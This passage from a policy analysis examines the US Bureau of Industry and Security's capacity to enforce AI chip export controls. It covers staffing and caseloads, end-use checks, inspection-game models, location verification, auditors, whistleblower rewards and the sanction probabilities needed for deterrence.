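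Most of the reported departures were outside enforcement. Nearly a fifth of the 218 people in the licensing unit left, including at least 15 licensing officers. About half of the roughly 85 people in the office that deals with foreign technology also left. If BIS replaced few of them, these two groups account for most of the drop, and enforcement lost comparatively few people. But several of the senior officials who left the licensing unit had worked at BIS for a decade or more, and new recruits can't quickly replace that experience. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and didn't want to change how they worked.

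BIS has since been recruiting and aimed to have 100 more staff by July 2026. Gibson Dunn's *Matt Axelrod Speaks to GIR About BIS Hiring Spree* (2026) quotes a former head of enforcement saying that "more agents means more investigations". In written testimony that July, Kessler did not mention whether BIS had reached the target. Bloomberg reported that most of the bureau's new money was for "hundreds" of enforcement jobs, but Kessler's figure of 299 positions is only 52 more than in 2024.

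### Twenty-three cases each

A BIS field agent handles 23 cases on average, according to the budget request, compared with 6 to 10 for agents who do similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI). The request's summary instead gives 26 cases, plus 19 leads that agents have yet to turn into cases, and BIS does not explain why the two caseload figures differ.

An agent who works 1,800 hours a year and divides them equally among 23 cases could spend about 78 hours a year on each. With 8 cases, the agent could spend 225. An investigation that takes 400 hours would therefore last about five years with the larger caseload and less than two with the smaller one. Five years is also the time limit for pursuing most export violations. In practice, agents concentrate on a few cases while the rest wait.

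BIS gave these figures in a funding request, so it had a reason to choose figures that made its agents look overworked. The agencies may also count cases differently. One might open a case for every suspicious shipment, while another opens one for a whole network. The comparison is good evidence that BIS agents are stretched, but not that they have exactly three times as much work.

The number of completed cases also suggests that the unit punishes only a small share of what it investigates. At 23 cases each, 150 agents would have about 3,450 open cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security took nearly 70 administrative enforcement actions in the latest year it covers, apparently fiscal 2024. Of these, 42 were export bans on people whom courts had already convicted. The remaining actions, fewer than 30, equal less than 1% of the estimated caseload. This count excludes criminal prosecutions,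 and many cases presumably end with a warning letter or turn out to involve no violation.

BIS stopped goods much more often than it punished people. In the same year, it completed more than 700 detentions of shipments worth over $313 million and made more than 2,600 seizures.

None of these figures separates AI chips from other goods, and neither do GAO's workload data or Kessler's testimony. The five known American prosecutions over AI chips are a tiny fraction of 3,450 cases, but investigators may be working on many more AI chip cases that they haven't made public.

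### No workforce plan

BIS doesn't seem to know how many people it needs. GAO found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan and had last tried to make one for the whole organisation in 2016. That plan estimated how often staff did each task and how long it took. It was meant to guide budgets through 2022, but BIS stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. Officials couldn't tell GAO what had happened to it because the employees who had worked on it had left.

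In March 2024 the Commerce Department produced a new assessment for BIS that called for more enforcement and technical experts. BIS told GAO that the assessment's staffing numbers came from a model, but didn't supply the model when auditors asked for the underlying analysis. GAO left the numbers out of its report because BIS considered them highly preliminary.

The bureau tracks completed work, such as licences processed and sites visited, but GAO pointed out that these counts don't include how long each task takes. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether 299 positions are half or a tenth of what the work requires. Officials said they were reluctant to plan more than a year ahead because of "volatility in the fiscal environment", and that legal spending limits often made them request fewer people than they wanted. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to write a long-term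 plan.

### What an end-use check can establish

BIS made 1,509 end-use checks in fiscal 2023, up from 1,033 in 2013, and more than 1,440 in 60 countries in fiscal 2024. It processed 37,943 licence applications in 2023, so it made about four checks for every 100 applications. That ratio is close to Denmark's 4.2% audit rate, but it overstates the share of licensed shipments that BIS checks, because some checks concern goods exported without a licence and a single licence can cover many shipments.

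The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) describes what happens at a check. Officials visit the buyer or distributor and try to establish whether the company is genuine, whether it received the goods, and whether it has used them up or sent them on. They then record one of three results:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Favourable | Officials detected no violation |
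| Unverified | Officials couldn't find the company or account for the goods |
| Unfavourable | Officials found a violation or false information |

About 25% of checks have an unverified or unfavourable result, which would be some 360 a year. BIS doesn't choose its targets at random, so this share can't be applied to all exports. An unfavourable result puts the company on an internal watch list and can lead BIS to refuse its licences. Agents also visit the American exporter to find out what it knew.

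A favourable result is weaker evidence. It can show that a server was in the right building on the day of the visit, but not where it will be next month, and it reveals little about remote users. A company can also deceive inspectors, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case.

Time also limits what agents can check. In countries that no resident officer covers, BIS sends two agents who usually make 25 to 30 checks in a week, or five or six a day. At that pace they can find out whether a company exists and has a plausible business, but they can't inventory a large data centre. Recording the serial numbers of 1,250 servers, enough to hold 10,000 chips, would take about 21 hours at one minute per server.

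BIS officers also have no police powers abroad, so they can inspect a company only if both the host government and the company allow it. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, note that American controls can cover deals in which no party is American, and a foreign government may not accept that the United States has a right to inspect them. If the government insists on arranging the visit, the company may have time to prepare. If it refuses the visit, BIS learns nothing about the goods.

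Since October 2022, BIS has been able to restrict a company when its government persistently prevents a check. This gives the government a reason to cooperate, but the restriction harms a company that may have done nothing wrong.

### Where nobody looks

In 2025 the bureau's 12 overseas staff worked in Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt, Helsinki and Ottawa. They would have averaged 120 checks each a year if they had made all 1,440, but visiting agents made some of them. Visiting teams went to countries outside the overseas staff's areas only every two to three years, according to the Senate subcommittee, because the teams had no budget of their own.

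The subcommittee found that four American chip makers nearly doubled their combined exports to Armenia and Georgia between 2021 and 2022, and that by 2023 their exports to Armenia were almost 12 times the 2021 level. Other researchers had found that companies in both countries were helping Russia obtain chips, but BIS made only five checks in Armenia and none in Georgia in fiscal 2022 and 2023.

Russia took up much of the inspectors' time in those two years. BIS made 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion, an average of 652 a year. If BIS made about 1,500 checks of all kinds each year, more than two-fifths were related to Russia, and about 850 a year were left for everything else, including AI chips bound for China.

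The increase to 25 officials abroad should help, though it isn't clear where the new officials work or whether every post is filled. Language may also limit what they can do in China. A former official told House staff that BIS had only one employee proficient in Mandarin when the official worked at the agency.

### What gets delayed or dropped

Kessler told Congress that enforcement officials have "more cases and leads than they can handle". BIS acknowledged in its budget request that the workload keeps agents from addressing many potential violations. It doesn't publish a list of the leads it drops, but agents presumably favour large cases with good evidence and a suspect they can arrest, so they are most likely to put off tips about small shipments or people in China. Some officials have also alleged that superiors held up chip inquiries, a problem that hiring more agents would not fix.

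The Senate subcommittee found that enforcement staff also can't examine every licence application in detail, so they use the watch list to decide which ones to examine more closely. This works for companies with a bad record, but less well for a front company set up last month, which has no record.

Investigators also rely on the licensing unit, because proving a violation requires someone to determine that the item needed a licence. In 2025, the unit had 33 technical staff doing this for about 150 investigators. If the bureau hired more investigators but no more technical staff, cases could be held up at the licensing unit instead. More money could also shorten investigations, as a former head of the bureau's Los Angeles field office argued in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025).

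Ordinary exporters have had to wait longer too. According to chip industry figures, licences to ship chips to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. The average for all goods in fiscal 2023 was 38 days, though the comparison is imperfect because the goods differ. BIS also processed about 25% fewer licences in 2025 than in 2024.

Staff losses may not explain that drop. The person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that applications fell by 15% and that a government shutdown lasted 43 days. If licensing stopped completely during the shutdown, the two together would produce a 25% fall. But they don't explain why licences took so long in the first half of the year, before the shutdown. Other people told Bloomberg that BIS had suspended licensing for months in early 2025 and that Kessler wanted to be able to review nearly every licence. The first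 person denied that tighter control had caused a backlog.

The November 2026 rule will add to the queue of licence applications because, as Morrison Foerster explain, chip sales to five more countries now generally need a licence. If BIS takes 76 days to decide, data centres facing the rule's 90-day deadline have two weeks to prepare their applications.

Companies also get less help with the rules. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that concentrates on enforcement and engages less with industry. According to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, the latest budget request won't change this because it includes nothing for guidance or outreach. The lack of guidance could make enforcement less effective. A distributor who misunderstands a rule may break it by accident, and an agent then has to spend time on a case that a phone call might have prevented. Distributors also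 can't spot suspicious buyers unless they know what to look for.

### Other agencies and governments

Other agencies besides BIS can also discover smugglers. BIS agents work inside 14 FBI field offices and alongside HSI and the Defense Department's criminal investigators in four other cities. In March 2025, BIS signed an agreement to work more closely with HSI, according to Guidepost Solutions' *Export Control Crackdown*. More people than the 150 BIS investigators could therefore pursue a chip case, but the FBI and HSI have many other priorities, and it is unclear how many of their agents work on exports.

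Agencies can also waste time when they don't share information. BIS writes reports on whether foreign buyers are trustworthy, but stores them on a classified website that few people at the Defense and Energy departments can use. Energy officials told GAO that they don't always know such a report exists. Officials at other departments said they had sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to start a dispute that would force BIS to share what it knew.

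The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) depends on local authorities for searches and arrests abroad. It counts Malaysia and Singapore among its partners. In 2025 it had an officer in Singapore but none in Malaysia, so its presence in Malaysia probably depended on visits. Malaysian customs officers found the 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in October 2026.

These governments mostly enforce their own laws, which overlap only partly with the American controls. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export restrictions. In February 2025 it charged three people with fraud over servers thought to contain Nvidia chips, alleging that they had lied to the suppliers about where the servers would end up. A buyer who told the supplier the truth would not have committed that offence.

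Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship American AI chips, which gives its customs officers a legal reason to stop a shipment even if nobody lied about it. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, added Huawei and SMIC to its restricted list in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need permission to supply either of them. That helps stop restricted companies from ordering chips directly, but does little about a finished server that someone diverts in a third country.

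## How can a small staff catch more evasion?

BIS makes about 1,450 end-use checks a year across all types of controlled goods, so inspectors won't visit most buyers of AI chips in any given year. The bureau could catch more evasion with the same staff by choosing better targets for its visits, or by having someone else supply the information. Choosing targets is difficult because the people under inspection react to the choice.

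### The inspection game

In game theory, an inspection game has an inspector and a possible violator who each decide what to do without knowing what the other has decided. In the earlier $50 million deal, a distributor who diverts the servers gains $53 million if BIS doesn't check and loses $100 million if it does. BIS's results are in invented points. A check takes 1 point of effort, and an undetected diversion does 10 points of harm. The example assumes that a check always exposes a diversion in time to prevent the harm and always leads to a penalty. Each cell gives the distributor's result in millions of dollars, then BIS's in points.

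| | BIS checks | BIS doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Distributor diverts | −100, −1 | 53, −10 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If BIS always checked, the distributor would comply, and BIS would do better to stop spending effort on checks. The distributor would then divert, and BIS would want to start checking again. The only stable outcome is for both to choose unpredictably. Let q be the probability that BIS checks and v the probability that the distributor diverts. The distributor does equally well by complying or diverting when q equals the break-even probability for this deal, which is 53 ÷ 153, or 35%.

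BIS has no reason to prefer either choice when a check costs exactly as much as the harm it prevents on average:

1 = 10 × v, so v = 10%

If the fine doubles to $200 million, the inspection probability, q, falls to 53 ÷ 253, or 21%. The diversion rate, v, stays at 10% because it depends only on the bureau's costs. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in a 1990 article, *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime*, that a heavier penalty leads to fewer inspections but does not reduce violations.

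Tsebelis's result depends on an inspector who reconsiders before every visit. In *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (1992), the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen replied that it holds only under narrow conditions. If BIS could commit to checking 36% of such deals, even when it kept finding nothing, the distributor would expect to lose by diverting chips and would comply. With the higher fine, checking 22% would be enough. William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook objected that a single encounter between two players is too simple a model, since real agencies meet the same people repeatedly and have a reputation to maintain. In the laboratory experiment reported in Heiko Rauhut's *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), participants could steal from one another and pay to inspect one another. Harsher punishment reduced inspections, as Tsebelis predicted, but it also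 reduced theft.

BIS agents already have more leads than they can follow, whereas the game assumes that BIS could check 35% of chip deals if it wanted to. A higher fine therefore wouldn't make them check less, and it would deter in the ordinary way. I think the formula for v, the cost of a check divided by the harm it prevents, still holds. Halving the cost of a check would lower the diversion rate in the example from 10% to 5%, even though a higher fine in the same model would leave it unchanged.

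### Watching past violators

In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington showed that an agency can get more compliance from the same number of inspections by dividing companies into two groups and watching past violators more closely. He was trying to explain why most American factories seemed to comply with pollution rules even though regulators rarely inspected them and hardly ever fined them.

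Suppose 1,000 companies can each gain $1 million a year by violating a rule, and an agency can carry out 100 inspections a year and collect at most $4 million from any one company. If the agency spreads its inspections evenly, each company faces a 10% chance of inspection and an expected fine of $400,000, which is less than its gain, so all of them violate.

Now the agency keeps a watch list, inspecting companies on it at a rate of 20% and those on the ordinary list at 5%. A company caught violating goes on the watch list, and one that passes an inspection there has an even chance of getting off it. The expected fine on the watch list is $800,000, still less than the gain from violating. But a watched company that complies also has a 10% chance each year of returning to the ordinary list. If the company values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, being on the ordinary list is worth about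 $3.4 million more to it than being watched, and the 10% chance of returning is worth about $300,000. Adding the avoided fine brings the benefit of complying to about $1.1 million, which is more than the gain from violating, so the company complies.

The lists settle at about 667 companies on the ordinary list and 333 on the watch list, with 33 moving each way every year. This still takes 100 inspections, but a third of the companies now comply, up from none. The drawback is that the other two-thirds still violate. Only companies that gain less than $200,000 from violating would comply while on the ordinary list.

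BIS could build on its internal watch list, which it already uses for companies that have had an unfavourable end-use check. The chance to get off the list should motivate established distributors and data-centre firms, which expect to be buying chips for years. It does little to deter a front company that won't exist next year. BIS would lose track of fewer front companies if the list followed owners and directors as well as company names.

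### Why some checks should stay random

Harrington's scheme fails if the agency stops visiting companies on the ordinary list, because none of them would be caught and moved to the other list. The agency also has no record by which to judge new companies. And if it looks only where it already suspects evasion, it can't find out what it is missing elsewhere.

But random checks are an inefficient way to find violators. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a test of this with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. The regulator roughly doubled the inspection rate for a random half of 960 industrial plants, but it had to assign the extra inspections at random instead of choosing the plants itself. Compliance rose only slightly.

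The extra inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own did, because inspectors already had a fair idea of which plants were worst. When inspectors chose where to go, they visited half of the plants less than once a year, and might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Duflo and her colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of these choices, and calculated that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. They also found that the regulator's information was poor, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

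BIS also seems to choose its targets with some skill, since a quarter of its checks have unfavorable results. Forcing it to make most of them at random would probably waste agents' time. But BIS probably has worse information than the Indian regulator, because a factory stays in place and has a visible chimney, while a server can be diverted with little visible change to the building that housed it.

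A small random share of visits is still useful for measuring diversion. If BIS visited 150 randomly chosen chip customers and found no diversion, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of customers were diverting. But 2% of customers could hold a large share of the chips. Sampling by chip would be better, because it would make a customer with 10,000 chips a hundred times as likely to be picked as one with 100.

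### Ten ways to check a chip

Officials need better information to target enforcement better, and most of the people who have it don't work for the government. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare ten methods that they think could be running within about a year. They looked for methods that don't require many more officials, so private companies would do much of the work.

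| Method | Effectiveness | How intrusive it is |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the data centre | High | Very |
| Short-notice requests to return particular chips | High | Somewhat |
| Estimating location from signal delay | High | Not |
| Inspection through fixed cameras | Medium | Somewhat, during set-up |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Somewhat |
| Stricter checks of who customers are | Medium | Not |
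| Audits of those customer checks | Medium | Not |
| Audits of how much computing cloud firms supply | Medium | Somewhat |
| Tracing sampled chips through shipping documents | Low | Not |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Not |

"High" means that a method is hard to evade even for buyers with state backing, and "low" means that a moderately resourced evader could get past it alone. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, not test results. Two of the three methods rated high are new to export controls, so I would treat those two ratings as unproven until somebody has tried the methods on buyers who are trying to avoid detection.

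Most of the methods also share the weakness that they examine chips at declared locations. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency used to concentrate on inspecting declared facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began to draw on a wider range of information about each country.

### Reports on each transfer

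Tax offices get most of their information from third parties, and chip sellers could similarly report to BIS. Each time a chip was sold, the seller would send BIS the chip's serial number, the buyer's name and the delivery address. A computer could then compare the chips a company had bought with those it said it held or had resold, and flag any difference. Such a system would pick up discrepancies like the one journalists found in Megaspeed's chips.

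BIS already has parts of this. Exporters file shipment details electronically before goods leave the United States. But these filings show what has been shipped, not what is on site today, and the general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. A few data centres with a special authorisation must keep such logs and report twice a year, and chip factories report quarterly on certain designers they work for. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the inventory rule and creating a central registry of serial numbers and owners, ideally covering re-exports too.

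They don't estimate what the registry would cost. The database itself should be manageable, since there are millions of chips and the IRS already handles billions of reports a year. Most of the cost would probably fall on the companies that have to report and on whoever follows up on missing entries.

No such registry existed in December 2026, but Nvidia has started to collect some of the information for itself. It now requires neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to give it their customer lists before it allocates them chips, according to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) relays in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia declined to comment and hasn't published the requirement. It can use the lists to turn down a customer, but that doesn't give investigators access to the lists.

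The main objection is that the reports would be weakest where smuggling happens. Three large distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics) sell to small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it means to divert the chips. A small foreign reseller may ignore an American reporting duty, or name someone other than the real buyer. This is partly why tracing chips through their documents gets a low rating. Still, a distributor could refuse to supply resellers who don't report, and a company's failure to report after buying 500 chips would be a reason to visit it.

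### Checking where a chip is

A location check works because signals have a maximum speed. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic signature that identifies it. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 200 × t kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 100 × t kilometres of the server.

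A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 2,500 kilometres away. A reply after 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 500 kilometres from the server. A slow reply shows much less, because ordinary network delay could also cause it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring warehouses it is in.

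The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 60 eight-chip servers.

Nvidia has already built a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026), but it did not say when the requirement would take effect. The tool is free, covers more than 100,000 chips, and combines signal delay with data from the servers (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia also plans to send its own inspectors to sites (Udinmwen, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*,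 2026) and to appoint a compliance chief who reports to the chief executive and the board (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026).

A location check works only after somebody has installed the chip and connected it to a network. Most of the known diversions seem to have happened before then, while the chips were still in crates. A chip that never connects is suspicious, but it may be sitting in a warehouse until a building is finished. Location checks also don't help with remote rental, because they confirm where a chip is but not who is using it.

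A cruder test is to ask for the chip itself. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate, which would check and return them. The burden on owners should be small, because removing the odd chip is routine. Staff at an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of a group of 1,056 Nvidia chips each year because of faults.

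The attraction for a small agency is that the sample doesn't have to grow with the site. If a share d of the chips is missing, the chance that a random request for k chips includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − d)^k

If a tenth of a site's chips are missing, a request for a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of revealing it, whether the site should hold 1,000 chips or 100,000. If half are missing, a sample of five has a 97% chance. If only 2% are missing, a sample of 20 has just a 33% chance, so the test is much better at finding large-scale diversion than small thefts. Visiting inspectors can also sample chips instead of recording every serial number. After the allegations in the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald add that inspectors should check that the machines run and that the people showing them round are who they say they are.

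No government makes such requests for chips today. The requests would require the central registry, plus secure storage and trained staff at each embassy, so the two researchers suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of checking. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported AI chips carry a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism must, as far as practicable, make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

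The text doesn't require location checks. The department may choose from about four kinds of mechanism, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic inspections aren't necessarily random or short-notice, and that a year is a long time to wait. Rehman makes a good point about the timing of visits, but the department could fix the problem when it writes the regulation, because the quoted wording doesn't rule out surprise visits.

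The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had reacted to the idea by saying "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. Two weeks later it decided to require its own tool, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend, at least for newer chips.

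Lawmakers moved in July to pass the bill and two others by adding them to the annual defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, agreed on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The other two bills are the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chip-making machines. Leaders expected to release the defence bill within days, and neither house had voted on it.

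If the requirement becomes law this month with its one-year deadline intact, it could take effect as late as December 2027. It would apply to chips exported, re-exported or transferred abroad, so it would probably miss most of those already in foreign data centres.

### Auditors from outside

BIS could also let accredited private firms carry out checks. An auditor might visit a data centre, direct a video tour of it, or review an exporter's files to see whether the exporter actually investigated its customers. An auditor could also compare a data centre's allocation logs with its bills to check whether any Chinese-owned customer exceeds the threshold in November's new remote-access rule. Avellar and Grunewald proposed this kind of audit when the rule was still hypothetical.

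BIS has no system for accrediting auditors, though Grunewald and Onni Aarne set out a design for one in March 2026. Exporters and data centres would pay for the audits, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of the cost. If an audit cost $100,000, it would add 0.04% to the cost of the chips at a site with 10,000 of them at $25,000 each, but 10% at a site with 40, so any audit requirement would need a minimum site size.

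An auditor paid by the company it audits may report what the company wants. Under Gujarat's pollution regulator, plants chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied this arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

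The researchers and the regulator changed the auditing rules for a random group of plants. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants began to pollute less. Because the changes were made together, we can't tell which mattered most.

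BIS could copy most of this. It could choose the auditor, collect the fees from the industry and pay the auditor itself, and use a few of its own visits to repeat audits. Repeating them would be harder than in Gujarat, because chips can leave a building between two visits, while a factory's chimney gives much the same reading a few weeks later. A discrepancy wouldn't prove that the auditor had lied, so the second visit would have to follow within days.

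Nvidia's inspectors have a similar conflict of interest, since they check customers who pay their employer. An earlier inspection by Nvidia staff apparently failed to stop the diversion of a $120 million order. Congress is now watching the company closely, which may make its inspectors stricter for a time.

### Paying for tips

Smuggling a thousand chips takes several people, and any of them, or a technician or bookkeeper who notices something odd, could report the others. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, gives informants 10 to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. An informant would receive $10 million to $30 million from a $100 million fine.

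If six people know about a scheme and each has an independent 5% chance a year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^6, or 26%. If a reward raised each person's chance to 10%, this would rise to 47%. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows why rewards should threaten large operations most, because more people know about each one. Rewards may also deter smugglers by making them distrust the people they work with, which inspections don't do.

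In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of fraud cases in health care, where informants can often claim part of what the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. The gap may overstate the effect of rewards, because health care also differs from other industries in other ways.

In 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a reward programme at BIS, funded by fines. The act isn't among the three chip bills that leaders have agreed to attach to the defence bill, so it will probably lapse when this Congress ends.

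Paying informants a share of the fine has a drawback, because the government can often collect least from the people most involved in smuggling. An informant who exposes a shell company with $1 million in the bank could expect $100,000 to $300,000, which may not be worth the danger. Paying rewards from a common fund would solve this. A tenth of the $324 million in penalties that BIS imposed in 2025 would have provided $32 million, nearly all of it from large companies.

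Rewards also attract useless tips. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people, and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers.

### When most alarms are false

Every method in this section produces suspicions that someone must investigate. Because most buyers are honest, even an accurate test can produce mainly false alarms.

If 40 of 2,000 foreign companies holding controlled chips divert them, a test that catches 90% of diverters and wrongly flags 5% of honest companies would flag 36 diverters and 98 honest companies. Only 27% of the flagged companies would be diverters. If an agent needs 40 hours to resolve each case, the honest companies would take up 3,920 hours, more than two agents work in a year. If there were 10 diverters instead of 40, only 8% of the flagged companies would be diverters.

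A second, different test could remove most of the false alarms among the 134 flagged companies. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would leave 32 diverters and 5 honest companies, so 87% of the remaining alarms would be real. However, eight diverters would escape instead of four. The two tests' mistakes may also be related, since an honest company with untidy records could fail both. Avellar and Grunewald recommend this kind of layering, with cheap location checks for everyone and video or a visit only where something looks wrong.

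More frequent checks produce more false alarms. If Nvidia's tool checked 100,000 chips every day and wrongly failed one check in 100,000, it would raise an average of one false alarm a day. The bureau's overstretched investigators could not take on these 365 extra cases a year.

For many technical checks, nobody knows the error rate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 such checks. One program distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, but the data came from cooperative users. No published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from a building's power use. Before BIS relies on a new check, it would be sensible to run it for a few months on companies BIS has already visited and found compliant, and count how many it flags.

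Someone also has to decide which alarms reach an investigator. Nvidia could clear up most of them with a phone call to the customer, which would save BIS a lot of work, but Nvidia would then be judging its own customers. BIS could limit that risk by requiring the company to log every alarm and the explanation it accepted. An agent could then reopen a random few each month.

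## How many staff would credible enforcement need?

GAO found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan, so there is no official estimate of the staff it needs. An outsider can still make a rough estimate by deciding how likely punishment must be to deter smuggling, then estimating the work required to make it that likely. Several of the inputs are guesses, and some of them change the result a great deal.

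### What counts as credible

Enforcement is credible if the probability of a sanction exceeds the break-even probability for those a penalty could deter. On the earlier figures, a probability of a few percent is enough to deter an established distributor. A smuggler who forfeits the gain and pays a fine of twice the purchase price breaks even at a probability of 20% when the mark-up is 50%, and at 35% when it is 106%. No realistic number of agents could deter a shell company with almost nothing to lose.

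A reasonable target is therefore a detection probability of a little over 20%. That would deter solvent smugglers at a 50% mark-up and anyone with more to lose. The present probability is perhaps 5% for a whole smuggling operation.

The target works for a whole operation only if the punishment covers all of its deals. Ten $50 million deals at a 50% mark-up earn $250 million in profit. If the government confiscates all of it and adds ten fines of $100 million, the break-even probability is 250 ÷ 1,250, or 20%, the same as for a single deal. If investigators can prove only one of the ten deals, the smuggler loses $125 million and still makes a profit of $125 million.

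Nuclear safeguards have a more explicit standard. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of material, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. If the plutonium could go into a weapon with little further processing, the agency aims to detect the loss within about a month. In its inspection plans, the agency has treated a 90% chance of detection as high and 20% as low. These are detection probabilities, so they aren't comparable with the 20% target for sanctions. The agency reports its findings to governments, which decide how to respond.

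BIS has no equivalent for chips. It could use the threshold in its November rule, roughly 570 chips, and aim for a 90% chance of detecting the removal of that many chips from a site within three months. At a site with 10,000 chips, inspectors would need to check a random sample of 40. At a site with 100,000, they would need to check about 400, because 570 chips are a much smaller share of the total.

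### From a flag to a penalty

A smuggler gets punished only if four things happen. Something has to flag the operation, such as a tip or a mismatch in the records. Agents have to investigate the flag, they have to prove a violation, and the case has to end in a penalty. Suppose the chances are 60%, 50%, 60% and 80%, each assuming that the previous step has happened. Then

sanction probability = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 14%

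All four inputs are assumptions. If agents investigated every flag instead of half, the result would rise to 29%, above the target. To reach 20%, they would have to investigate about 70% of flags.

The 60% chance of a flag is optimistic because BIS would need better information than it has now, perhaps from a sales registry and location checks. Epoch AI guesses that 25% of smuggling becomes public. The table shows how the result depends on the chance of a flag.

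| Chance of a flag | Sanction probability if agents investigate half the flags | If they investigate all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% |
| 25% | 6% | 12% |
| 60% | 14% | 29% |
| 90% | 22% | 43% |

With a 25% chance of a flag, the sanction probability is 6%, close to the earlier guess of 5%. Both numbers rest on weak evidence, so their agreement suggests only that the inputs are not absurd. The second row also implies that if only a quarter of operations raise a flag, BIS can't reach 20% by hiring agents to investigate flags, however many it hires.

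The four chances multiply, so a 10% increase in any of them raises the sanction probability by 10%. But some have more room to increase than others. Raising the chance of a flag from 25% to 60% multiplies the sanction probability by 2.4. Investigating all flags instead of half doubles it. Imposing a penalty in every proven case instead of 80% of them raises it by only 25%.

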